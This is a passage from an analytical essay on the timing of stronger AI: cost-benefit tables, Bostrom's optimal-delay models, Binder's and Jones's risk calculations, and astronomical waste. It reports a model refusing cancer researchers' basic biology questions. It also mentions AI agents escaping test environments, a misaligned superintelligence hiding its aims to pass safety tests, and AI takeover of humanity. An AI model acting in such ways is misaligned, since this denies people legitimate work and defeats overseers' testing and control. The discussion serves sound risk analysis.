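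Defenders can also try to prove that a program has no flaws of a particular kind. Experts used to need years to do this for even a small program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely shared software libraries in a project with a firm called Theorem. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (Hidden errors in software), Claude started from existing tests that run a program on many different inputs, and turned them into exact mathematical statements. It then wrote proofs that the code could not crash under the stated conditions, and a separate program checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that testers had missed for years, including one that appears only when a program processes an image of about 64 megabytes.

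If a proof shows that no input can cause a certain kind of crash, even a cleverer attacker cannot cause it, whereas a model that searches a program for bugs and finds nothing may have missed one that a stronger model will find next year. But a proof guarantees only what it states. Anthropic's proofs apply to simple programs that run one task at a time on a particular type of chip, in a simulated version of the Linux operating system. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that someone must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that might go wrong once people use it. An attacker could also trick an employee into revealing a password, which no proof about code would prevent.

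Google DeepMind has applied the idea to widely used software. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's engineers and AI agents proved that the encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The proof ran to millions of lines, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for humans to check. Like the count of 123 libraries, these figures measure protective work. Nobody knows how many break-ins either project will prevent, so the figures can't be weighed directly against the harm that AI-assisted attackers do.

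### Present balance and next step

Suppose researchers solved all these difficulties and could express every benefit and harm in the same unit. They might find that existing AI brings 100 units of benefit and 40 of harm a year, and that stronger AI would bring 160 of benefit and 120 of harm.

| | Benefit | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| Stronger AI | 160 | 120 | +40 |
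| Change from one to the other | +60 | +80 | −20 |

The alternative to stronger AI is the AI we already have, which people would go on using during a delay. Both kinds do more good than harm, but moving to the stronger one adds 80 units of harm a year and only 60 of benefit, a net loss of 20. The stronger AI's positive balance is therefore not enough reason for developers to go ahead with it.

The same mistake can work against AI. If existing AI brought 40 units of benefit and 60 of harm, its balance would be −20, and many people would want to stop there. But if stronger AI would bring 150 units of benefit and 90 of harm, moving on to it would gain 80 units. The record of present AI, good or bad, is therefore not enough to decide whether to delay. The decision depends on how much benefit and harm the next model would add.

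The figures for stronger AI may also change over time, for instance if its harms are worst at the start. A delay would then postpone the good years as well as the bad ones. Suppose existing AI has a balance of +60 a year and stronger AI has a steady balance of +40. Over ten years, launching stronger AI now yields 400. Waiting a year yields 60 plus nine years at 40, or 420, so the delay gains 20. If the balance of stronger AI is instead +40 for its first two years and +100 a year after that, launching now yields 880. Waiting a year yields 60, then 80 over the two bad years and 700 over the seven good years that remain, or 840. The delay then loses 40, even though the first year of stronger AI is worse than another year of existing AI. It would help only if people used the extra year to make the bad years shorter or milder.

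Nobody has such figures for stronger AI. Studies of present AI can suggest which harms and benefits are growing, but the next model may do things that the last one could not. This can happen quickly. In the bug-finding tests, the best score rose from one bug to 15 over a few generations of models.

### Rare disasters

Records of past harm are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose the existing AI in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would destroy 100,000 units. The average loss would be 100 units a year, which changes the balance from +60 to −40. But there is a 98% chance that no disaster happens in the first twenty years. In that case, anyone who relied on the record would report +60 each year and wrongly conclude that the technology was worth having.

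The usual way to include a possible disaster is to multiply its probability by the loss it would cause and add the result to the other harms. Insurers do this for house fires, whose frequency they know from experience. Nobody has such experience of disasters caused by strong AI, so the probability has to come from arguments and expert judgement, and estimates vary enormously. Leaving the disaster out because nobody can measure its probability would treat that probability as zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate.

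Some people object that a large enough disaster will dominate the calculation however small its probability, so imagining a terrible enough accident could make almost any technology look unacceptable. This is a good reason to ask for evidence that the disaster could happen, and to check whether the conclusion holds with a lower estimate. The objection is weaker against estimates of 10% or more, like Hubinger's, than against estimates of one in a billion.

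The case for delay depends on how much waiting would lower the risk, as in the earlier count of lives lost and saved by a year's delay. Someone who thinks the risk is serious could therefore reasonably oppose a delay that would reduce it too little.

### Speeding up the protective uses

A general delay slows good and bad uses together. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a way to reduce the risk of human extinction. People would speed up technologies that protect against harm, slow down those that cause it, and try to get the protection first. This approach is appealing because it doesn't require choosing one pace for all technology. A government could pay for software verification and vaccines while restricting models that help people design pathogens.

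The main objection is that many good uses cannot be separated from bad ones. Anthropic cannot build a model that finds bugs for defenders but not for attackers. Metz explains that AI systems learn to verify software through the same trial-and-error training that has made them good at proving mathematical theorems, so even training a model to protect software may make it a better reasoner. Restrictions on bad uses can also block good ones, as cancer researchers discovered when Fable 5 refused to answer basic biology questions.

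The strength of this objection depends on the use. Self-driving software is easy to separate from harmful uses because it is of little help to anyone who wants to write malware or build a weapon. Good and bad uses of bug-finding are nearly impossible to separate by what the model can do, and those of general reasoning are even harder to separate.

Developers and governments can separate good uses from bad ones by controlling who gets access and when. If the maintainers of important software receive a new model three months before the public, they can find and repair many flaws before most attackers can look for them. This was part of the case for limiting the release of Mythos. Early access works only while no rival offers an equally good model, and only if the developer can tell defenders from attackers, which is difficult with governments because their security agencies often both defend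 and attack.

Spending can also improve protection without changing what any model can do. A hospital that gets funds to replace its old scanners becomes harder to attack, whatever happens to AI. In the earlier example, suppose such spending cut the yearly harm from stronger AI from 120 units to 70. Some of this protection would also work against existing AI, and might cut its harm from 40 units to 25. The balance would then be +75 for existing AI and +90 for stronger AI. Moving to stronger AI would gain 15 units a year instead of losing 20, before counting the cost of the protection and any chance of disaster. If stronger AI never came, the spending would still prevent 15 units of harm a year.

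## How long people now alive should want to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate how long a delay of strong AI should last. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only benefits and harms to particular people, in this case those now alive. Critics object to that choice on moral grounds, but it is a useful place to start because people now alive are the ones who would die during a delay. If even they should want to wait, the argument that waiting only does harm is doubtful.

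### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the untreated disease stands for background mortality, the rate at which people die of causes other than strong AI. The operation's risk stands for the probability of catastrophe, which he limits to the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. The improving surgeons stand for safety research.

Bostrom's first model ignores improvements in safety and compares only launching strong AI now with never launching it. Without strong AI, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If the probability of catastrophe is p, launching gives (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years of life, and never launching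 gives 40. Launching therefore gives more expected years if p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which both options give the same average lifespan. When a reader objected to it, Bostrom replied that calling this risk acceptable would be misleading. A 4% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 56 years on average, but many people would rather have 40 years for certain. The figure also depends on radical life extension. If strong AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

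### When waiting is worthwhile

In Bostrom's second model, humanity can also launch later, after more safety research. The model uses the hazard rate of death, which is the chance per year of dying, given survival so far. Bostrom sets this rate at m₀ = 1/40 before launch, which gives an average of 40 remaining years, and at m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. A launch today has catastrophe probability p₀. Safety research lowers this probability at a continuous rate r, so it is p₀e^(−rt) for a launch after t years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.

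The average person's expected remaining years of life are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The first term counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

To find the best date, compare what a person loses and gains by waiting slightly longer when the current risk is p. She may die before the launch, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so she loses m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years of expected life for each year of waiting. She gains rp/m₁ because the launch becomes safer, and one more year because she lives through the wait itself. The loss and the gains are equal when

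p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Waiting is worthwhile while the risk is above this threshold, and launching is best once the risk has fallen to it. If p₀ starts above the threshold, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

For a starting risk of 50%, the formulas give these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | 50% |
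| 1% | 69% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary, so the longest waits come in between. How slow is too slow depends on the starting risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year but starts at 95%, the best wait is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, but a reader who recalculated it found that his own formula gives 31.4.)

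The argument that waiting only does harm corresponds to r = 0. People should then launch immediately at any risk below 97%, the same threshold as in the choice between now and never. With a starting risk of 10%, a year's wait would add about one year of life before the launch but take away about 31 expected years after it. The argument therefore holds only if safety research achieves almost nothing. If the risk instead starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting the optimal time raises expected lifespan from 700 years to about 910.

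The exact date matters less than the decision to wait. In the same case, waiting either five or fifteen years would give about 875 years, only 4% less than the best wait.

### Deaths during the wait

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 240 million people would die during a 3.9-year delay and 580 million during a 9.4-year delay. Strong AI might not have prevented all of these deaths, but anyone who favours such a delay has to accept deaths on roughly this scale. About 0.76% of people die each year, so on the earlier count of lives, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.76 percentage points.

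The timing model makes delay look more harmful than actual death rates would. Its hazard rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year. That would be about 205 million deaths, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people now alive will die several decades from now, and a constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years.

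The threshold depends only on the death rate at the time of the decision, so it is easy to correct. With a death rate of 0.76% and risk that falls by 10% a year, the threshold drops from 19% to 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% rises from 9.4 years to 20. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because people now alive would age during the wait and die at a higher rate. If their death rate rose by nearly 4% a year, leaving them about 40 years to live on average, the best wait would be about 15 years. From a starting risk of 10%, it would be about three and a half years, whereas Bostrom's constant death rate gives no wait. His more elaborate models use the same rate, so their waits are probably too short as well.

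One reader worried that a calculation that gives a three-year wait today would give another three-year wait next year, so nobody would ever launch. This would not happen in Bostrom's model, because the risk would fall in the meantime and shorten the remaining wait. But the launch date could still slip if each year's decision also included the babies born since the last one. The population would then hardly age, its death rate would stay near 0.76%, and the best wait in the corrected example would grow from about 15 years to about 20.

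### Individual death and human extinction

The best wait is much longer if the aim is to save humanity rather than as many people now alive as possible. Bostrom cites *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* by Binder (2021), which weighs state risk against step risk. State risk builds up with time spent in a situation, such as living with nuclear weapons. Step risk comes with each move to a new situation, such as launching strong AI.

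Binder's rule is to wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose this background risk is 0.1% a year. If another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, an increase of 1.1%, humanity should wait. It should launch once the growth has slowed to 0.1% a year.

If the background extinction rate is λ and launch risk falls at a constant rate r, the threshold is λ/(λ + r). This is Bostrom's threshold with human extinction in place of an individual's death, assuming no danger remains after a successful launch. If λ is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 1% instead of 19%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% is about 38 years instead of 9.4.

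The two models differ so much because they count different losses. A death from cancer a year before a successful launch is a loss of about 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's model but no loss in Binder's, because humanity survives. The same difference could make some governments dangerously impatient. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would, by the same rule, launch at a risk of about 9%, which might be rational for the government but far too early for humanity.

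### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom's first two models treat all years of life as equally valuable. He then changes this in several ways, with these effects on the best wait from a starting risk of 50%:

| What the model includes | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
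| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Both of these, and risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33, while the 40 years without strong AI count as about 18. Successful strong AI is then worth less than two ordinary lives instead of 35. In the choice between now and never, the break-even probability falls from 97% to 44%.

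Strong AI might also make life better, which favours an earlier launch. If each year after launch is worth two ordinary years, the break-even probability rises from 44% to 72%. But this effect has a limit, because the better life after launch would be, the more valuable it is to improve the chance of reaching it. At the same discount rate, with risk that falls by 10% a year, people should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good that life would be.

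Impatience can be a reason for either a longer or a shorter wait. If strong AI only lengthens life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% increases the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years, for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. If it also doubles the quality of life, the same change reduces the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

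Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a formula from health economics in which doubling a life makes it only about 67% more valuable, so an even chance of the doubled life is worth less than keeping the present one. This caution lengthens the waits, but usually by less than a change in the rate of safety progress would.

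### Why a late pause could achieve more

A year of safety research may be much more useful at some times than at others. Bostrom divides the time before strong AI is widely deployed into two phases. In the first, strong AI does not exist yet, and researchers can study only weaker systems. The second begins once a developer has built strong AI, when researchers can examine the system itself and use it to speed up their work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress that slows as they run out of easy problems.

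In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months of the second phase, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% thereafter. A starting risk of 50% would fall to 35% after 3.6 months and 26% after 1.3 years, but only to 20% after 6.3 years. If researchers instead paused for 1.3 years during the first phase, when he supposes risk falls by perhaps 5% a year, it would fall only to 47%.

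The late pause therefore lowers the risk by 24 percentage points and the early one by 3. On a simple count of lives, the late pause would save nearly 2 billion people on average, while at most about 80 million would die because of the delay.

In this scenario the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. These are the times at which Bostrom assumes progress slows down, so the precise lengths come from his assumptions. The more general lesson is that people should stop waiting when research stops achieving much.

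If progress is so much faster in the second phase, it may even be best to hurry through the first. Suppose that strong AI is five years away, risk starts at 50% and safety improves by 5% a year until then. If developers could skip those years, the best plan in the model would be to skip all five and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that researchers would make just as much progress at the end with five years' less preparation, and that developers who had raced to build strong AI could then pause.

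A late pause is also risky because the finished system could escape from the laboratory while developers wait, much as weaker AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. Bostrom's model omits this risk because it assumes that all the danger comes at launch.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which danger also builds up during development, and the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75%. A 12-month pause starting when AI can automate coding, with research computing power moved to safety work, lowers it to 15%, and no later pause does better. Earlier safety research protects more of the development that follows, but it becomes less relevant as AI systems change. The best pause in this model therefore comes when AI systems are advanced enough to be worth studying but before most of the danger has passed.

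### Launching when the tests go well

A pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous a system is. Bostrom adds this to the two-phase model by supposing that nobody knows the starting risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time they reduce its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its remaining risk.

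At the first test, about two months into the pause, the average risk would be 40%. A rational observer would lower that estimate to 24% if the system passed and raise it to 64% if it failed. The best plan is then to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, the expected wait is 1.4 years for a system whose starting risk is 1% and 8.9 years for one whose starting risk is 99%.

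Tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In that scenario they lengthen it from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the middle years of the pause is 10% a year instead of 5%, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both outcomes are better overall, because the extra waiting goes to the systems that need it.

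Real tests could be less informative. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or abilities. If a dangerous system can pass a test as easily as a safe one, passing is no reason to lower the estimate of risk. Tests are also useless if the people in charge would launch the system regardless of the result.

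### Old, sick and poor people

The average hides large differences between people. The threshold formula also works for one person if m₀ is her own death rate. With risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who wants to live as long as possible should prefer an immediate launch up to these levels of risk:

| Person | Yearly death rate | Highest risk for an immediate launch |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with two years left on average | 50% | 82% |
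| 80-year-old in a rich country | About 5% | 32% |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% |
| Average person at today's world death rate | 0.76% | 6% |
| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0% |

The 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects strong AI to give everyone. A launch this year would not make her any less likely to die next year, so she should wait until she begins to age, provided the launch is still becoming safer. The patient would almost certainly die during the same wait. No date is best for both of them, and a date based on the average would be too early for the 20-year-old and too late for the patient.

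Bostrom argues that poor people should also prefer earlier dates, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average, because their lives are shorter. Some moral views give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and these views favour launching sooner if the worst off are mainly old, sick and poor people.

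This argument works only if the benefits reach poor people. Suppose that only one person in ten received the treatments and lived for 1,400 years, while everyone else still had 40 years left. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even probability in the choice between launching now and never launching would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Anyone who favours an early launch for the sake of poor people therefore has to show that those people would get the treatments.

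People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch to protect her grandchildren, and a young man might accept an earlier one to save his parents. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

The case for speed would be much weaker if life after about 70 added little to a person's welfare. Strong AI would then offer old people less, while young people would still risk losing most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects the idea that late life adds little because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which strong AI might cure. Many old people want more time even now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

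### Unknown risk and unknown progress

Nobody knows the starting risk or how fast research would lower it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites surveys with median estimates of 5% to 10% for the probability of catastrophe. If risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of zero for both of those figures and 12.6 years for Marcus Williams's estimate of 70%.

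Estimates of safety progress are no more certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage of development by about 64%, far more than the 10% in Bostrom's middle case. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* instead assumes that a 12-month pause would bring the probability of catastrophe down to 40%, and calculates from this how productive safety research must be. Other judgements about the pause give productivity figures that differ by a factor of almost two. Such a model can help compare ways of using a pause, but it can't show that a pause works, because it assumes this from the start.

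Waiting can still be best when the rate of progress is uncertain. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and research is equally likely to lower it by 1% or by 50% a year. People should launch immediately if they know progress is slow, and wait 3.9 years if they know it is fast. If they do not know, the best fixed wait is about 3.5 years. This reduces expected lifespan by about 33 years if progress is slow, but raises it by more than 500 if progress is fast. They could do better by watching the research and launching early if progress turns out to be slow.

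### One launch and one decision-maker

Bostrom models a single launch, although developers will probably improve and release strong AI in many steps. He acknowledges this but expects the same trade-off to apply to a gradual process. That seems right for the deaths that occur while people wait. It is less clear for the danger from the AI, because each step could reveal a problem in time to fix it or go wrong itself.

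A more serious simplification is that one decision-maker chooses the date. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead models a race between developers. Safety still improves with research time, and a launch with no safety research almost certainly produces a misaligned system. But each developer has to weigh this danger against the chance that a rival will launch first.

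Suppose the best wait is 3.9 years but a rival will launch in six months. The leading developer then has only those six months to reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and halves each year, it would drop to about 35% in that time. If the developer waits longer, people will face whatever risk the rival's system carries. Bostrom's formula gives the launch date that people now alive should want, which may be years later than any date a single company can choose.

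### Longer lives and better medicine

Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years with that figure, and only slightly shorter, at 9.1 years, if people would live for a million years after a successful launch. A much lower figure has a larger effect. If strong AI raised the average remaining lifespan only from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be 19.5 years.

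Even if slow clinical trials delayed the cures until ten years after launch, the best wait would grow by only about a month, because people who lived to receive them would still gain centuries of life.

Medical progress without strong AI would make waiting less harmful. If ordinary medicine doubled the average remaining lifespan to 80 years, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Bostrom adds that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. Some readers complained that he works through such cases without estimating how likely they are. He replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait, but that technical progress in it has been slow.

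Death rates could also rise. AI just short of strong AI could help people make new biological weapons or raise the risk of a major war. Bostrom thinks a sudden change around that time is more likely to be for the worse. In the two-phase scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if background mortality doubled once strong AI became possible.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

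Bostrom denies that his analysis implies any particular policy. He writes that nobody can simply set the date of strong AI and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He also told readers that he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one possible part of a more complex moral view.

Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may still act on. Bostrom defends it as a way to study a hard moral question one part at a time.

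Häggström reasonably fears that people will use the paper to justify haste, since Bostrom writes in the abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But the paper's models give much less support to launching strong AI as soon as it works. If the risk at that point is 20% or more, a pause of at least several months is better in most of Bostrom's two-phase scenarios. A developer who cites the paper and refuses to pause must therefore believe that the risk is already low, or that even the first months of work on the finished system would do little to reduce it.

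## Whose welfare counts, and who may accept the risk

In his timing models, Bostrom counts only people now alive, and the best delay is usually less than ten years or none at all. More than twenty years earlier, he had worked out the implications of the impersonal view, on which the welfare of possible future people also matters. That view can justify a far longer delay, because a catastrophe would prevent every later generation from existing.

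### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an argument for haste. The stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so any delay in settling space wastes some of those lives. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
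2. About 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, or 10²³ people in all.
3. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ possible lives, which is ten trillion.

If computers could run simulated people with experiences like ours, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, should care much more about safety than speed, even though speed also seems enormously important. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can affect the date of space settlement by only years or decades. An existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of the future, far more than the small fraction lost to a delay. He calculates that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

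Suppose a civilisation could flourish at a steady level for a billion years. One per cent of that is ten million years, so cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point gains as much on average as a ten-million-year delay loses. The size of the population doesn't matter, because it scales the gain and the loss equally. If humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only a million years, the same cut would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

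The result depends on giving future welfare full weight. If we discounted future welfare by 1% a year, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of delay. But at that rate, one death today would be as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend.

The ten-million-year figure also leaves out the background risk of extinction, which Binder's waiting rule includes. If that risk were 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel the one-percentage-point gain, so the impersonal view favours a long delay only if the world is fairly safe in the meantime.

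Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view would give more weight to speed. If nobody alive could expect to benefit from space settlement, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster he compared in scale to poverty and disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of radical life extension within their lifetimes below about 1%. People now alive might therefore gain immensely from advanced technology if it arrived before they died.

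### If AI carried on without humans

Some opponents of delay argue that the usual case for it is not really utilitarian. An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the stars, but an AI that killed or disempowered humanity might settle them itself, and its successors might have lives worth living. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer humans to equally happy machines, they argue, so anyone who counts an AI takeover as the loss of the whole future must be relying on a preference for the human species.

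These critics agree that human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. But if the distant future would be about equally good either way, the decision depends on what existing people could gain or lose. They may die in an AI takeover or of diseases that an earlier launch would have cured. The critics think speed is the better choice for people who put the risk fairly low, for example below 15%.

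How far this objection weakens Bostrom's argument depends on how good the AIs' civilisation would be. If it would be worth 90% as much as the one that would otherwise exist, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of one million years instead of ten million. At 99.9%, the same cut would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years. The objection therefore succeeds only if the AIs' civilisation would on average be at least as good, or so nearly as good that the difference hardly matters.

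Supporters of delay reply that AIs would probably not care about what people value. Critics answer that nobody has good evidence about what AIs will value. They also suggest replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether the preference still seems fair.

If we knew nothing about the two civilisations, we might be justified in treating them as equally good on average, but a takeover would be evidence about the AI's values. An AI that killed eight billion people to get what it wanted would have shown little concern for the welfare of others, and might show no more for the minds it created. The AI might also have no experiences. Many philosophers think consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. If they are right, AIs could be conscious, but they wouldn't necessarily be happy.

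Delay would also leave more options open. If people survive and become convinced that machines can have good lives, they can still create such machines, whereas a civilisation of AIs might never bring humans back. The critics could reply that humans might refuse to create these minds or treat them badly. This worry is real, but it seems weaker than the one about an AI that has just killed everyone.

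Other supporters of delay favour humanity much as parents favour their own children, without thinking them better than anyone else's. The critics compare an AI takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, but children do not normally kill their parents, and they usually inherit much of what their parents cared about. The critics are right that a special concern for humanity isn't utilitarian, but this is an objection only for someone who thinks all good moral reasons are utilitarian.

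### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Strong AI could make people richer as well as healthier. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk of extinction they should accept in return. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones measures this with a number called γ (gamma) and gives a year of life at consumption c the value

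u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where ū is a constant that makes life better than death. If γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before.

Jones sets the average American's consumption at 1. He estimates from what US policymakers spend to save lives that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. The formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c when γ is 2. A year at today's consumption is then worth 6, and a year at twice that consumption is worth 6.5. A year of unlimited consumption is worth 7, only one-sixth more than a year at today's level.

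In one version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. If γ is 1, people should use it for 40 years. Their consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk would be 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the average American should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

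In a second version, all the danger comes at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Launching is better than never launching if the risk of extinction is below these levels:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
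| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones considers values of γ above 1 more plausible. At those values, people should take only small risks for wealth, even infinite wealth, but much larger ones for health. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra television does, and a lower risk of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI. In the model, halving the death rate makes a person's expected future about a third more valuable after discounting. For that gain alone, people should accept a risk of up to 25%.

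Poorer people should accept more risk for growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption, compared with six times for the average American. At a yearly risk of 2%, she would want to use the AI until her consumption had risen by about 70%, while the average American would want to stop immediately. As with medical benefits, this assumes that the growth reaches her.

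One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but the two concern different choices. If AI makes people richer but not healthier, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero, as Bostrom would expect. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because in Jones's model never launching AI would deny longer lives to every later generation. Bostrom's argument is about launching later, which denies longer lives only to the people who live during the delay.

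The same distinction matters for all of Jones's limits, which compare launching now with never launching. He notes that it may be best to wait if safety research can lower the risk. Suppose it lowers the risk by 10% a year, γ is 2 and AI would halve the death rate. Jones's other assumptions then imply that waiting a little longer is better than launching whenever the risk is above about 5%, even though launching at a 29% risk would be no worse than never launching. If AI brought only wealth, the threshold for waiting would be about 1.6%. An extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, also gives non-zero pauses in some cases now that its author has corrected an error in the code.

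Under these assumptions, when the risk is already low, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.2 percentage points and AI would bring only wealth, or by at least about 0.65 points if AI would also halve the death rate. The second figure is close to the 0.76 points from the earlier count of lives, although the two calculations rest on quite different assumptions.

### Paying for safety

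Besides delaying AI, people can spend money to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much spending to make it safer would be justified. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

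In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, and research could remove at most half of that risk. Spending the equivalent of one year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best policy is still to spend 8.3% a year.

Jones also drew many combinations of assumptions at random. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged more than 8% of output a year and was at least 1% in most cases. Little or no spending is justified when the risk is very low and money does little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these results. Klement reports in *preventing the terminator scenario* that the figure rises to 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

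Jones's two papers make it hard to justify neglecting safety out of concern for people now alive. Even purely selfish people should pay a lot to lower a 1% risk. But funding safety research does not require a delay, and if the research works quickly, a long delay becomes less useful.

### When faster growth is safer

Humanity already faces dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and slower growth could prolong them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies when faster technological progress would make long-term survival more likely.

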